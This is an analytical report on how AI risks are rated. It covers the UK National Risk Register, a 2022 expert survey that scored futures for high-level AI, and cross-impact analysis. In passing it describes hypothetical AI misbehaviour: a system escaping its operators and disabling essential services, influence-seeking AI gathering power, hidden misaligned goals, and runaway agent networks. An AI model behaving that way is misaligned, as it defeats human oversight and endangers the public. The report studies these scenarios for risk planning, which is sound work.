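The UK government treats trends and events separately. Its National Risk Register is the public version of a classified assessment of the most serious risks facing the country. The *National Risk Register 2025* (2025) was the first edition to draw on an assessment that officials update as risks change. The latest edition, the *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), came out on 14 July 2026. According to the government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), it contains 87 separate risks and eight linked scenarios.

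A government department rates each risk, and an independently chaired panel of technical and scientific experts reviews the rating, according to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026). The department rates a *reasonable worst-case scenario*, which is the worst plausible version of the risk excluding highly unlikely extremes. Guidance released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) explains that this rule is meant to stop officials from comparing the best case for one risk with the worst case for another. The guidance requires departments to base each scenario on suitable evidence, such as intelligence reports, accurate data or historical precedent.

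Likelihood has five bands: below 0.2 percent, 0.2 to 1 percent, 1 to 5 percent, 5 to 25 percent, and above 25 percent. Each boundary is five times the one before it, so the bands distinguish rare risks from very rare ones. The impact score runs from 1 ("minor") to 5 ("catastrophic") and depends on the most severe consequences across seven areas, including human welfare, the economy and the environment.

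A pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen is among the highest-rated risks, with an impact of 5 and a likelihood of 5 to 25 percent. Its scenario assumes that up to half the population develops symptoms. Failure of the water supply also has an impact of 5 in this edition, because further analysis showed that it would disrupt essential services much more than officials had thought. A score can therefore rise because officials understand a risk better, even if the danger has not grown.

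The likelihood score is easy to misread. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessments*, an older page from the register's website, defines it as the chance that the reasonable worst case itself occurs at least once in the period. Suppose minor cyberattacks on hospitals happen every month and cause 1 unit of harm each, while a crippling attack has a 2 percent chance of happening within two years and would cause 500 units. Over two years, the minor attacks would cause 24 units of harm, more than the crippling attack's expected 10. The risk matrix would show only the crippling attack, so a reader who saw 2 percent might think that attacks on hospitals were rare.

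The period also differs between risks. Officials assess malicious risks over two years, because such threats change quickly, and other risks over five. A malicious risk with a 4 percent chance over two years falls in the band from 1 to 5 percent. If the threat stayed constant, its chance over five years would be

1 − 0.96^(5/2) ≈ 0.097

or nearly 10 percent, which belongs in the next band up. If an attack using AI and an accident involving AI were equally likely in any given year, the attack could therefore get a lower likelihood score.

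Officials can also change a rating by grouping risks differently. The Record reported that an earlier edition rated cyberattacks on several infrastructure sectors together as "moderate", but rated failure of the national electricity grid as "catastrophic", even though a cyberattack could cause it. The 2026 edition lists a cyberattack on water infrastructure as a separate risk.

The labels also mean different things in different exercises. According to ITPro's *Threat of cyber attacks to national security*, an earlier edition associated "catastrophic" with more than 1,000 deaths and tens of billions of pounds in damage. In the study of 272 experts, the top level began at a million deaths. A government that put both sets of ratings on one chart would be comparing disasters of very different sizes.

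### AI as a chronic risk

The UK government separates *acute* risks, sudden events such as a flood or terrorist attack, from *chronic* risks, which do damage gradually over many years. It classes AI as chronic, along with climate change and antimicrobial resistance, and assesses it by a different method in its Chronic Risks Analysis of July 2025. AI has no position of its own on the matrix, so readers cannot use the register to compare it with a pandemic.

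AI still affects the ratings of other risks. Departments have to show how it could cause or worsen sudden events, and the official guide gives the example of AI automating cyberattacks and making them easier to launch. When the government added seven risks to the new edition, Defence Online (2026) reported that AI was making cyberattacks more sophisticated and widespread.

In February 2026, a member of Parliament asked whether the next edition of the register would include scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system. The minister, Dan Jarvis, replied that the 2025 edition already referred to AI as a chronic risk (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). None of the additions described in the guide to the 2026 edition is a loss-of-control scenario.

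This classification fits some AI futures better than others. If many AI systems gradually took over work that people no longer understood, the damage might build up over years, as it does with chronic risks. But if one system escaped its operators and disabled essential services within a week, that would be an acute emergency. The UK's method could accommodate that scenario, though officials would struggle to find the data or precedents the guidance calls for. They already face a similar problem with the unknown pathogen and handle it by stating an assumption about how many people fall ill.

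### Events, trends and links between risks

The four exercises rated different kinds of things, so a high score in one doesn't mean the same as a high score in another.

| Exercise | What people rated | Links between risks |
|---|---|---|
| Bioengineering scans | Mostly developments already under way | Discussed but not scored |
| UCL crime workshop | Types of crime that could happen many times | Not scored |
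| Canadian survey | Mostly trends, with some events | Respondents chose links for seven of the 35 disruptions |
| UK register | Events | Departments describe how chronic risks affect events |

For each of seven disruptions, the Canadian respondents picked two others that it would make more likely. Policy Horizons concluded that six closely linked disruptions, including the one about AI, were even more likely than their ratings suggested. That follows only if respondents ignored the links when they rated likelihood; otherwise, raising the ratings counts the links twice.

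None of the exercises gave separate ratings to a future dominated by one AI system and a future shaped by many. The Canadian description of AI "running wild" is closer to the second, but it doesn't specify how many systems there are or whether any is in control.

### What later events have tested

Later events provide some evidence about the bioengineering scans, mostly about their timing. In 2017, Wintle and colleagues listed human genome editing among the issues most relevant within five years, and before the next scan a researcher had announced the birth of two girls with edited genomes. They expected general-purpose technologies for responding to new pandemics to matter most after more than ten years, but within three years developers were using such technologies to make Covid-19 vaccines.

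Kemp and colleagues chose these and a few other developments themselves. They did not check all 20 issues from 2017 or the 50 or so that missed the final list, so the examples can't show whether a high score predicted anything. They also cite early studies in which their method of combining private scores with discussion did well against prediction markets. Those studies compared forecasts that could be checked against events, which is not possible for a suitability score of 700. Kemp and colleagues planned to repeat the scan every three years and suggested that future rounds systematically review accuracy.

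Testing the crime workshop's ranking would require comparing the damage from all 18 crimes. The Cabinet Office reported in 2026 that realistic fakes were spreading false news faster than ever. This supports the workshop's concern about impersonation, its top choice, but blackmail or phishing could still have done more harm.

It is too early to judge most of the Canadian estimates, and some will remain open to dispute even in hindsight. Policy Horizons set no threshold for when society "cannot keep up" with AI, so two people could look at the same country in 2030 and disagree about whether the disruption had occurred.

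Planners can be right to rate a type of disaster as a high risk and still prepare for the wrong version of it, as the UK did before Covid-19. Officials had prepared for a pandemic, but they had based the reasonable worst case on influenza. The Cabinet Office says they have since broadened their approach to cover all five routes by which diseases spread.

The UK's likelihood scores are the easiest of the four sets to check, because they are percentages for a fixed period. If 20 independent risks each had a likelihood of 5 to 25 percent, one to five of them should occur on average in that period. The Cabinet Office already lists the emergencies of the past year, including storms, a meningitis outbreak and record June heat. To test the ratings, officials would also have to record whether each event was as bad as its reasonable worst case, because a milder storm wouldn't count as the event they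 had rated.

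## An expert survey that scored futures for high-level AI

In *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022) asked experts to rate how likely various developments were and how they would affect security. Some of these developments could lead to a single powerful AI agent, and others to many interacting systems. The researchers then grouped the results into four futures. All three worked at the National Intelligence University, which trains staff of the US intelligence agencies, but they wrote in a personal capacity.

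Kilian and colleagues posted the preprint on 6 November 2022, about three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and published the article in the journal *Futures* in August 2023. The ratings record what some people who followed AI closely thought in 2022, and many of them may have changed their minds since.

### Fourteen dimensions in three groups

The study used a variant of morphological analysis with 14 dimensions in three groups: how the technology changes, how competition and risk develop, and who controls AI.

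| Group | Dimension | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Technological transitions | Capability | Low; moderate; AI ecology; AGI |
| | Takeoff | Slow; moderate and uncontrolled; moderate and competitive; fast |
| | Diffusion | Decentralised; multipolar; centralised |
| | Timeline | Under 20 years; 20 to 40; over 40 |
| | Accelerant | Unused computing power; a new insight; embodiment or new data |
| | Paradigm | Current methods; new methods; a hybrid |
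| Socio-technical ecology | Race dynamics | Cooperation; isolation; monopolisation; arms race |
| | Main class of risk | Misuse; failures; structural change |
| | Main technical risk | Goal misalignment; influence-seeking; inner misalignment |
| Control | Safety techniques | Current ones work; new ones needed; custom ones needed |
| | Developer | Coalition of states; country; institution; individual |
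| | Region | US and Western Europe; Asia-Pacific; Africa or Latin America |
| | International governance | Weak; moderate; strong |
| | Corporate safety governance | Declines; improves moderately; strengthens |

Six of these conditions concern whether one system dominates or many interact. *AGI*, or artificial general intelligence, is a system that equals people in every field and can improve itself until it far surpasses them. In an *AI ecology*, many systems and agents interact and adapt, and reach human or superhuman ability in multiple fields. This condition is based on Eric Drexler's model of AI services.

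In *centralised* diffusion, one laboratory or government programme keeps the advanced system to itself. In *multipolar* diffusion, leading companies in several countries have comparable technology, and in *decentralised* diffusion, anyone can get the technology through open-source networks. A *fast takeoff* is a jump from AGI to superintelligence within minutes, hours or days.

None of the 14 dimensions directly separates futures with one AI system from futures with many. AGI and AI ecology come closest, but both are levels of capability, and a world could contain both. To describe a single-agent future, a reader has to combine AGI, centralised diffusion and a fast takeoff. Even then, the definitions don't require the system to gain decisive influence.

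### Who answered

Kilian and colleagues contacted universities and research groups with programmes on AI risk, AI companies with safety teams, and organisations that study threats to humanity's survival. They also approached published researchers and recruited through conferences and online forums. Kilian, then a graduate student, posted a call for participants titled *AI Alternative Futures* on the forum LessWrong. The two forms would each take less than five minutes, and people could skip any question.

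The survey received 79 responses on likelihood but only 42 on impact. At least 37 of the likelihood responses therefore had no matching impact response, so the two scores for a condition come partly from different people. The authors suggest that many experts found the impact questions harder because those questions required speculation and value judgements.

Respondents rated their own familiarity with the subject so that the authors could tell experts from enthusiasts. The worksheet for the full survey, also titled *AI Alternative Futures*, offered four answers, from "very familiar" to "unfamiliar", for AI safety, AI governance, long-term risk and existential risk. Because the survey was anonymous, nobody could check these answers against a respondent's record.

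As in the study of 272 experts, the people who volunteered may have been more worried about AI than their colleagues. But they rated a fast takeoff, the best-known scenario of AI risk, less likely than the authors had expected. Fast takeoff is central to the arguments of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, two of the most influential writers on AI risk.

### The two scales

Respondents rated likelihood in five steps from "very unlikely" to "very likely", on a scale adapted from the MITRE Corporation, an American non-profit research organisation. The online form gave two different sets of percentages for these steps. "Very unlikely" meant 5 to 20 percent in the introduction but 0 to 10 percent just above the questions. An expert who thought an event had a 15 percent chance would have to choose "very unlikely" under the first definition and "unlikely" under the second.

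The rating scale also varied between questions. "Unlikely" was the second-lowest rating for takeoff speed but the lowest for the timeline. The form mistakenly described the "over 40 years" option as high-level AI arriving before 2040. Respondents could guess the intended meaning, but errors like these make small differences between ratings hard to trust.

Respondents to this form were instructed to base all their likelihood ratings on the assumptions that AI could become radically transformative this century, that it could improve itself, and that no other catastrophe would interrupt its development. Someone who thought transformative AI had only a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2100 could therefore still rate a fast takeoff "likely".

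For impact, respondents chose one of five answers, from "greatly increase" to "greatly decrease" security, with "no effect" in the middle. The reported results are on a scale from 0 to 1, where higher numbers mean more disruption.

### The ratings

These are the average ratings for the six conditions and for influence-seeking, in which AI systems acquire resources and power to pursue their goals.

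| Condition | Impact | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| AGI | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| AI ecology | 0.32 | 0.66 |
| Centralised diffusion | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| Multipolar diffusion | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Decentralised diffusion | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| Fast takeoff | 0.88 | 0.45 |
| Influence-seeking | 0.84 | 0.65 |

Respondents considered the components of a single-agent future more dangerous but less likely than those of a many-systems future. Kilian and colleagues conclude that experts had become less certain about the powerful-agent scenario and were confident that many agents would interact. They also report a decline in the belief that a single institution will discover and control advanced AI, but they compared their results with surveys that asked different questions. To measure a decline, they would have needed to ask a similar group the same questions earlier.

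Nor does an average near 0.5 show that experts were uncertain. The respondents could also have been confident but evenly divided.

Some of the differences are too small to mean much. Suppose the individual ratings had a standard deviation of 0.25 and the respondents were a random sample. The margin of error would be

1.96 × 0.25 / √79 ≈ 0.055 for likelihood

1.96 × 0.25 / √42 ≈ 0.076 for impact

The 0.04 gap in impact between a fast takeoff and influence-seeking could then easily be due to chance, while the 0.15 gap in likelihood between AI ecology and AGI probably would not be. But the respondents volunteered, and a different group could have produced a different gap.

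### What respondents thought they were rating

The survey's wording weakens the comparison between AGI and AI ecology more than its sample size does. The online form offered "high narrow" capability, defined as AI that matches or surpasses people at most tasks, with each system limited to its own domain. It did not mention an ecology of interacting agents. The worksheet used similar wording. Both mentioned AI services, but a respondent could have expected excellent specialised tools without expecting them to form an adaptive network.

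The rating of 0.66 is therefore better evidence that experts expected specialised AI than that they expected a many-systems future. That future's low impact rating has the same weakness, because a respondent who pictured separate programs for translation, accounting and medical diagnosis would have had little reason to worry about failures spreading from one agent to another.

The high likelihood of influence-seeking doesn't necessarily mean that the experts expected most AI systems to seek power. The form asked which alignment problem could be the most prominent and dangerous once AI was advanced, and an expert could answer "influence-seeking" because it seemed the hardest problem to solve. The authors thought the result was striking and connected it with an OpenAI experiment in which teams of AI agents playing hide-and-seek learned to build shelters and to hoard objects so that the other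 team couldn't use them.

The instructions for scoring impact make it risky to compare conditions from different dimensions. Kilian told participants on LessWrong that the point was to rank the conditions within each dimension from best to worst. Anyone who followed this literally would have given a fast takeoff a high score for being the worst of four speeds, and influence-seeking a high score for being the worst of three technical problems. Comparing the two scores would not show which was worse overall. The MIT AI Risk Initiative later avoided this problem by having experts rate every risk on the same defined levels of harm.

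"Low impact" is ambiguous too. If the authors spaced the five answers evenly from 0 to 1, "no effect" would be 0.5. AI ecology's 0.32 would then mean that respondents expected it to make the world somewhat safer, and the 0.5 for a competitive takeoff would mean that they expected its benefits and dangers to cancel out. Readers who took 0 to mean "no effect" would instead interpret 0.32 as mild harm and 0.5 as considerable harm.

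Finally, respondents rated the likelihood of the three timelines at 0.42, 0.66 and 0.43, which add up to 1.51. High-level AI can arrive for the first time only once, so these ratings cannot all be probabilities. The form included a warning that many conditions overlapped, which is true of AGI and AI ecology but not of the timelines. Yet the authors write the ratings as percentages and at one point describe the result for 20 to 40 years as a probability of almost 70 percent.

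*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a larger survey published 14 months after the preprint, avoided this. It asked respondents to divide 100 percent among possible long-run effects of high-level AI, including "extremely bad" ones such as human extinction. It also asked directly about extinction, in three wordings, and the median answers were 5 or 10 percent. These were close to the figures for "extremely bad" outcomes, which suggests that respondents mostly had extinction or something similarly severe in mind when they gave those figures. Kilian and colleagues' separate ratings don't allow such a check.

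### Averaging pairs and looking for links

Kilian and colleagues next matched each condition with conditions from the other dimensions and averaged their scores. AGI and a competitive takeoff, for example, gave

impact = (0.74 + 0.50) / 2 = 0.62

likelihood = (0.51 + 0.55) / 2 = 0.53

The researchers rounded the average impact to 0.6 and treated the pair of conditions as one element of a possible scenario. This average is not the probability that both conditions will occur.

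The researchers averaged the ratings of all the conditions in each dimension and calculated correlations between the dimensions. The highest correlation, 0.994, was between the main class of risk and the main technical risk. The correlation between the timeline and the developer was 0.993. The strongest negative correlation, −0.9, was between the accelerant and international governance.

Averaging the conditions first removes most of what these correlations were supposed to show. Suppose one expert rates a fast takeoff 0.9 and the other three speeds 0.1, while another rates a slow takeoff 0.9 and the others 0.1. They hold opposite views, but both average 0.3 for takeoff. The averages largely reflect how freely each person gives high scores, so timeline and developer could be highly correlated even if respondents saw no connection between when AI would arrive and who would build it. The bioengineering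 horizon scans dealt with these differences in scoring by standardising each participant's scores.

Correlations between individual conditions are more useful. For example, ratings for a fast takeoff had a strong negative correlation with ratings for a timeline of over 40 years, though this doesn't show that a longer wait would make the takeoff slower.

The authors also treated the conditions as points in a network and used an algorithm to divide them into communities. It starts with small groups and keeps merging the two whose merger most increases the number of links within groups, compared with what chance would produce. It found two communities:

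- AGI, fast takeoff, centralised diffusion, a timeline under 20 years, an arms race, weak governance and influence-seeking were in one.
- Multipolar and decentralised diffusion, moderate capability, a timeline over 40 years, cooperation and strong governance were in the other.

This is the survey's best evidence that experts associate the components of a single-agent future with one another. But nearly all the alarming conditions are in one community and nearly all the reassuring ones are in the other, so the division may partly reflect the difference between pessimists and optimists. AI ecology is not among the 36 conditions in the published list of community members. The communities aren't scenarios, because one contains both multipolar and decentralised diffusion and the other contains two takeoff speeds.

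### From clusters to four futures

The authors then grouped the pairs with *k-means clustering*. Each pair is a point on a chart with impact on one axis and likelihood on the other. The analyst chooses the number of clusters, and the algorithm places that many centres on the chart. It assigns each point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its points, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. The squared distance between a pair and a centre is

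d² = (pair's impact − centre's impact)² + (pair's likelihood − centre's likelihood)²

Kilian and colleagues settled on four clusters. They matched each condition to the cluster where it scored highest, then wrote a narrative for each group.

| Future | How AI develops | Advanced AI arrives | Main danger | Overall rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing Act | Slowly, with decentralised access | After about 2062 | Misuse, especially cyberattacks | Low impact, moderate likelihood |
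| Accelerating Change | At a moderate, competitive pace, among several leading companies | About 2042 to 2062 | Structural change that outpaces institutions | One of the more plausible futures |
| Shadow Intelligent Networks | Through a widely distributed network of agents | About 2042 to 2062 | Misaligned goals and runaway networks | Low impact, moderate likelihood |
| Emergence | In a fast takeoff under centralised control | Before 2042 | Influence-seeking and hidden misalignment | Very high impact, somewhat unlikely |

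In *Balancing Act*, countries turn inward after the Covid-19 pandemic and international cooperation declines. The big technology companies lose their lead in innovation, while online communities of researchers explore new approaches such as quantum machine learning. Governments spend much of their effort defending against increasingly complex cyberattacks.

In *Accelerating Change*, powerful technology companies take over functions that once belonged to states. AI gains new abilities through embodiment, or learning with a real or simulated body. Safety standards improve despite the geopolitical rivalry, a combination found in few similar scenarios, according to the paper.

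In *Shadow Intelligent Networks*, researchers discover that general abilities can arise when machines communicate with one another. No single machine needs to be very capable, but the network adapts in ways its makers struggle to control. This is the survey's closest equivalent to a many-systems future.

*Emergence* is its closest equivalent to a single-agent future. An AI arms race leads governments to treat the technology as a strategic asset and take control of some companies. In a country outside the West, existing methods keep improving until a better use of available computing power causes a sudden jump in ability. The resulting system may seek power or have absorbed goals its developers cannot detect.

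### What similar scores can show

Clusters based on impact and likelihood help sort a long list of futures by severity. A team that takes one future from each part of the chart avoids choosing four that are all mild or all catastrophic. In this survey, fast takeoff and centralised diffusion average 0.82 for impact and 0.42 for likelihood, while AI ecology and multipolar diffusion average 0.44 and 0.66. The two pairs are far apart on the chart, so a different future can represent each pair.

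But pairs can have similar scores without belonging in the same future. The comparison below uses the survey's published ratings but does not appear in the survey.

| Pair | Average impact | Average likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival in under 20 years, with decentralised diffusion | 0.59 | 0.46 |
| Arrival after 40 years, with a fast takeoff | 0.61 | 0.44 |

These pairs would probably fall in the same cluster, although high-level AI cannot first arrive both before 2042 and after 2062. The algorithm uses only the conditions' scores, so swapping the names of any two conditions from the same dimension, while leaving the scores in place, would not have changed the clusters.

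K-means also returns as many clusters as the analyst asks for, whether or not the points form natural groups. The call for participants said that users of the method could choose many clusters for detail or a few for longer narratives. The four futures are therefore not evidence that the ratings contained four distinct groups.

A cluster of pairs is not a scenario either. A complete scenario needs one condition from each of the 14 dimensions, but each condition belongs to more than 40 pairs, which may be scattered across several clusters. Someone has to decide where each condition goes and explain how the conditions fit together. *Emergence* is coherent because of the story the researchers wrote, perhaps with help from the network analysis, and not because of the clustering.

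### Checking the count

The following count is a recalculation from the published list of dimensions, not something Kilian and colleagues report. They refer throughout to 47 conditions and 15,116,544 combinations, but the list contains 46. Four dimensions have four conditions and ten have three:

4 × 4 + 10 × 3 = 46 conditions

4⁴ × 3¹⁰ = 15,116,544 combinations

The number of combinations is correct for 46 conditions, so 47 seems to be a slip. The number of pairs is harder to explain. The authors say that 1,120 remained after they removed redundant and inconsistent ones. Even 47 conditions can form only 1,081 different pairs, and the 46 on the list form 1,035. Of those, 54 join two conditions from the same dimension, such as fast and slow takeoff, which leaves

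1,035 − 54 = 981 pairs

The extra pairs probably came from three further conditions. The survey also asked about superintelligence emerging from the internet, from a global network of smart devices, or from narrow AI systems that merge. These are not among the 14 dimensions, but they do appear in the network communities. Matching each of them with the other 46 conditions adds 138 pairs:

981 + 3 × 46 = 1,119

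That count of 1,119 is one short of the reported 1,120. If the total was reached this way, the consistency check removed almost nothing beyond pairs from the same dimension. The paper's example of an inconsistent pair is a condition matched with itself. The total might instead come from counting every pair in both orders, which would give 1,962 for the 46 conditions, and then removing 842, but the near match with 1,119 makes that less likely.

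The check removed so little that it would have let through some plain contradictions. Low capability, for example, means AI stays about as capable as it was in 2022, while a fast takeoff requires it to become superintelligent within days. An ordinary cross-consistency assessment would exclude that pair. Here, the average of the pair's two ratings would have gone into the clusters with the rest. The authors clustered only pairs, so the 15 million complete combinations never received scores.

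### Exploration, not prediction

Kilian and colleagues acknowledge a strong Western bias among their respondents and expect that it affected the futures they inferred. This matters most for *Emergence*, which places the most dangerous takeoff in Asia. Most morphological studies convene one small group, but they recruited widely because they saw little established knowledge and broad disagreement on the subject. On LessWrong, Kilian called the survey "rather ambiguous" and joked that it was teaching him what not to do with surveys.

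Their defence is that they were exploring futures, not predicting which would happen. The online form described the project as "not about prediction or forecast, nor statistics", and the paper concludes that forecasting a specific path is untenable. On this view, the ratings only had to be good enough to spread the scenarios across a range of likelihoods and impacts.

That is a fair defence of the four narratives. A government could use *Shadow Intelligent Networks* to ask who would shut down a failing network of agents, regardless of how likely the survey rated that scenario. The exercise also gave serious attention to the danger from many systems at a time when the best-known accounts of AI risk centred on one powerful agent.

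The defence doesn't cover the paper's claims about what experts believe. The authors use the ratings as measurements when they report that confidence in a fast takeoff has fallen, or that influence-seeking is more likely than they had expected. A reader does the same by picking *Shadow Intelligent Networks* over *Emergence* because one is "moderately likely" and the other "somewhat unlikely". Both uses are affected by the form's two meanings for "very unlikely", and by the possibility that people who rated specialised AI tools never pictured a network of agents.

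## Allowing for conditions that depend on one another

Kilian and colleagues knew that some conditions in their survey depended on others, and some participants raised this as a concern. They told respondents to rate each condition independently and planned to examine the links separately. But the averages and correlations they then calculated don't give the *joint probability*, the probability that several conditions occur together, which is needed to compare two complete futures. The survey's ratings are compatible with a very wide range of joint probabilities.

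### One set of ratings, two rankings

The comparison below is an illustrative calculation from the survey's published ratings, which Kilian and colleagues do not report themselves. Bundle A contains the main components of a single-agent future, and bundle B contains components of a many-systems future. B's takeoff is "moderate and uncontrolled", meaning that capability rises unexpectedly and probably too fast for institutions to adjust.

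| Bundle | Condition | Impact | Likelihood rating | Rescaled likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | AGI | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.25 |
| A | Centralised diffusion | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| A | Fast takeoff | 0.88 | 0.45 | 0.24 |
| B | AI ecology | 0.32 | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| B | Multipolar diffusion | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.43 |
| B | Moderate, uncontrolled takeoff | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.29 |

The average impact is 0.79 for A and 0.49 for B. If planners also average the likelihood ratings, as the survey did for pairs, they get 0.45 for A and 0.62 for B. Multiplying likelihood by impact then puts A ahead, 0.35 to 0.31.

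An average is not a joint probability, however, so suppose the planners try to calculate one. They first rescale the ratings so that each dimension adds up to 1. The four capability ratings total 2.06, for example, so AGI gets 0.51 / 2.06 ≈ 0.25. This treats the conditions in a dimension as mutually exclusive, which is doubtful for AGI and AI ecology. If the planners also assume that the three dimensions are independent, they can multiply:

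P(A) = 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.24 ≈ 0.015

P(B) = 0.32 × 0.43 × 0.29 ≈ 0.040

B now leads, but the calculation makes the strong assumption that the conditions are independent. A fast takeoff probably makes centralised control more likely, because a system that becomes superintelligent within days gives rivals no time to catch up. If the dependence were as strong as possible, the probability of A's three conditions occurring together would equal that of the least likely one, 0.24. The corresponding limit for B is 0.29, and A then leads again.

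| How the planners combine likelihoods | Likelihood of A | Likelihood of B | A's likelihood × impact | B's likelihood × impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average the ratings | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| Rescale and assume independence | 0.015 | 0.040 | 0.012 | 0.020 |
| Rescale and assume the strongest dependence | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.14 |

The products use unrounded figures. Each row uses the same expert answers, so only the rule for combining them can change the ranking.

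With these impact scores, A leads whenever its joint probability is more than about 62 percent of B's. Modest dependence between the conditions can be enough to put A ahead. Suppose B stays at its independent value of 0.040, but AGI raises the probability of centralised diffusion from 0.25 to 0.35, and the two together raise the probability of a fast takeoff from 0.24 to 0.30. The probability of A becomes 0.25 × 0.35 × 0.30 ≈ 0.026, and A moves just ahead of B.

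The calculation also treats an impact of 0 as "no harm". If 0.5 meant "no effect" instead, B's average of 0.49 would mean almost no change in security, and A would be the more harmful bundle under all three rules. Averaging the impacts is also a guess, because nobody asked respondents how harmful the three conditions would be together.

### How far apart the joint values can be

The limits on the joint probability of two conditions extend to any number of them:

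max(0, p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all *n* occur) ≤ min(p₁, p₂, …, pₙ)

The upper limit is the probability of the least likely condition. The lower limit is above zero only when the conditions are so likely that all of them must sometimes occur together. Three conditions with probabilities of 0.9 each must occur together at least 70 percent of the time, because each fails in 10 percent of cases and the failures together cover at most 30 percent. For three conditions, the lower limit is above zero only if the probabilities add up to more than 2. Those in bundle A add up to much less, so its lower limit is zero.

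The separate ratings therefore allow any value from 0 to 0.24 for A and from 0 to 0.29 for B. Surveying more people would not narrow these ranges, because even perfectly accurate probabilities for single conditions do not show how those conditions depend on one another. Planners have to ask about this dependence or make an assumption about it.

### Cross-impact analysis

Cross-impact analysis is the oldest formal method for examining how conditions depend on one another. It began as a card game called *Future*, which Gordon and Helmer made for the Kaiser Aluminum and Chemical Company in the mid-1960s. Each card described an event and its probability, and players rolled a 20-sided die to determine whether it happened. If it did, they turned the card over to see which other events had become more or less likely. In 1968, Gordon and his colleague Hayward programmed a version of the game on a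 computer at the University of California, Los Angeles.

*Cross-Impact Method* (Gordon, 1994) sets out the procedure that grew out of this. Analysts choose a set of events, usually 10 to 40, and experts estimate the *initial probability* that each will happen by a given year. For every ordered pair of events, the experts then estimate the *conditional probability* of the second event if the first happens.

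In some studies, experts estimate each event's initial probability assuming that none of the other events has happened, and analysts add the influences between events afterwards. In others, the experts' estimates already take the other events into account, and analysts check whether those estimates are consistent with one another. Analysts who confuse the two kinds of estimate will count the influences twice or not at all.

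If the initial probabilities already take the other events into account, they limit the possible answers to the conditional questions. In Gordon's example, one event has a probability of 0.5 and another has a probability of 0.6. By the limits on joint probabilities, both must happen in at least 10 and at most 50 out of 100 possible futures. The probability of the first event, given the second, must therefore be between 10/60 ≈ 0.17 and 50/60 ≈ 0.83. In general,

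(P(1) + P(2) − 1) / P(2) ≤ P(1 | 2) ≤ P(1) / P(2)

where P(1 | 2) is the probability of event 1 if event 2 happens, and any limit below 0 or above 1 becomes 0 or 1. An expert whose answer falls outside the limits has to revise either the answer or an initial probability. Gordon considers what experts learn from this to be one of the method's major benefits.

### The simulation, and a mistake it can hide

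Once the matrix of judgements is complete, a computer plays the card game thousands of times. The program works with odds, the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. In another of Gordon's examples, one event has a probability of 0.40 and a second has a probability of 0.25, which rises to 0.60 if the first happens. Suppose the first event is AI systems automating AI research and the second is one project gaining a decisive lead. Automation then raises the odds of a decisive lead from 0.25/0.75 ≈ 0.33 to 0.60/0.40 = 1.5, multiplying them by 4.5.

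In each run, the program does the following:

1. It picks an undecided event at random.
2. It draws a random number between 0 and 1. The event happens if the number is below its current probability.
3. It multiplies the odds of the other events by the factors for this event happening or not happening.
4. It repeats these steps until it has decided every event.

If the program picks automation first and draws 0.31, automation happens, because 0.31 is below 0.40. The probability of a decisive lead then rises to 0.60, so a draw of 0.52 would produce one. If automation had not happened, the probability of a lead would have dropped to (0.25 − 0.40 × 0.60) / 0.60 ≈ 0.02, and the same draw would have produced no lead. After thousands of runs, analysts can count how often each event happened and how often both did.

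Gordon's table also contains the reverse judgement, that if the second event happens, the probability of the first rises from 0.40 to 0.50. Both conditional judgements are within the limits, yet they contradict each other. The probability that both events happen is 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.24 when calculated from the first event, but 0.25 × 0.50 = 0.125 when calculated from the second. The program picks the events in random order, so with only these two events it would report roughly the average, 0.18, which hides the conflict.

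Analysts who use the formula for the limits to check the judgements are treating them as ordinary conditional probabilities, so the two routes must agree. A defender of the method could argue that the routes needn't agree because each judgement describes what an event causes when it happens first, but the formula takes no account of which event comes first.

Analysts can also rerun the simulation with a different input. In an example about the chemical industry, Gordon set the probability of more government intervention in innovation to 100 percent, and the probability of declining returns on research rose from 20 to 29 percent. Planners can test policies in the same way. A government could represent stricter competition rules by lowering the probability of a decisive lead, then see which other events become less likely.

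Such a test works only if the judgements describe causes. *A probabilistic cross-impact methodology for explorative scenario analysis* (Roponen and Salo, 2023) gives the example of a building with a heat alarm and a smoke alarm. If one goes off, the other is more likely to go off too, but neither causes the other. Setting off the heat alarm by hand would not make smoke more likely. Similarly, an expert might think secret AI projects and fast takeoffs tend to occur together because an arms race leads to both. A law against secrecy might then do little to slow a takeoff.

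### From single numbers to ranges

Simulation is also a poor way to estimate the probability of a rare scenario. If bundle A had a probability of 0.015, it would appear an average of 15 times in 1,000 runs, but chance could easily make the count 8 or 22. In *Some probability problems associated with cross-impact analysis*, Jackson and Lawton (1976) expressed misgivings about the practice of the time and gave bounds on the probability of events occurring together that could replace the simulation.

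Salo, Tosoni and colleagues (2022), in *Using cross-impact analysis for probabilistic risk assessment*, apply a similar idea to whole scenarios. They measure the link between two conditions with a multiplier:

C = P(a | b) / P(a)

A multiplier of 2 means that *a* is twice as likely if *b* holds, and that *b* is twice as likely if *a* holds. Because the value is the same in both directions, using multipliers halves the number of questions and rules out the contradiction in Gordon's table.

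Experts can give a range for each multiplier instead of a single number. Salo and colleagues treat every answer as a constraint on the probabilities of all possible scenarios, then use mathematical optimisation to find the lowest and highest overall risk within those constraints. Their example is a nuclear waste repository. In that kind of work, they point out, an estimate may overstate the risk but should not understate it. Planners can use an upper limit to guard against underestimating the risk, which they can't do with a single best guess.

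Suppose experts say that AGI makes centralised diffusion between 1.5 and 2.5 times as likely. The probability of both would then be between 0.09 and 0.15. Bundle A requires both and a fast takeoff, so this one answer would lower the upper limit on its probability from 0.24 to 0.15. Answers about the other two pairs of conditions might lower it further.

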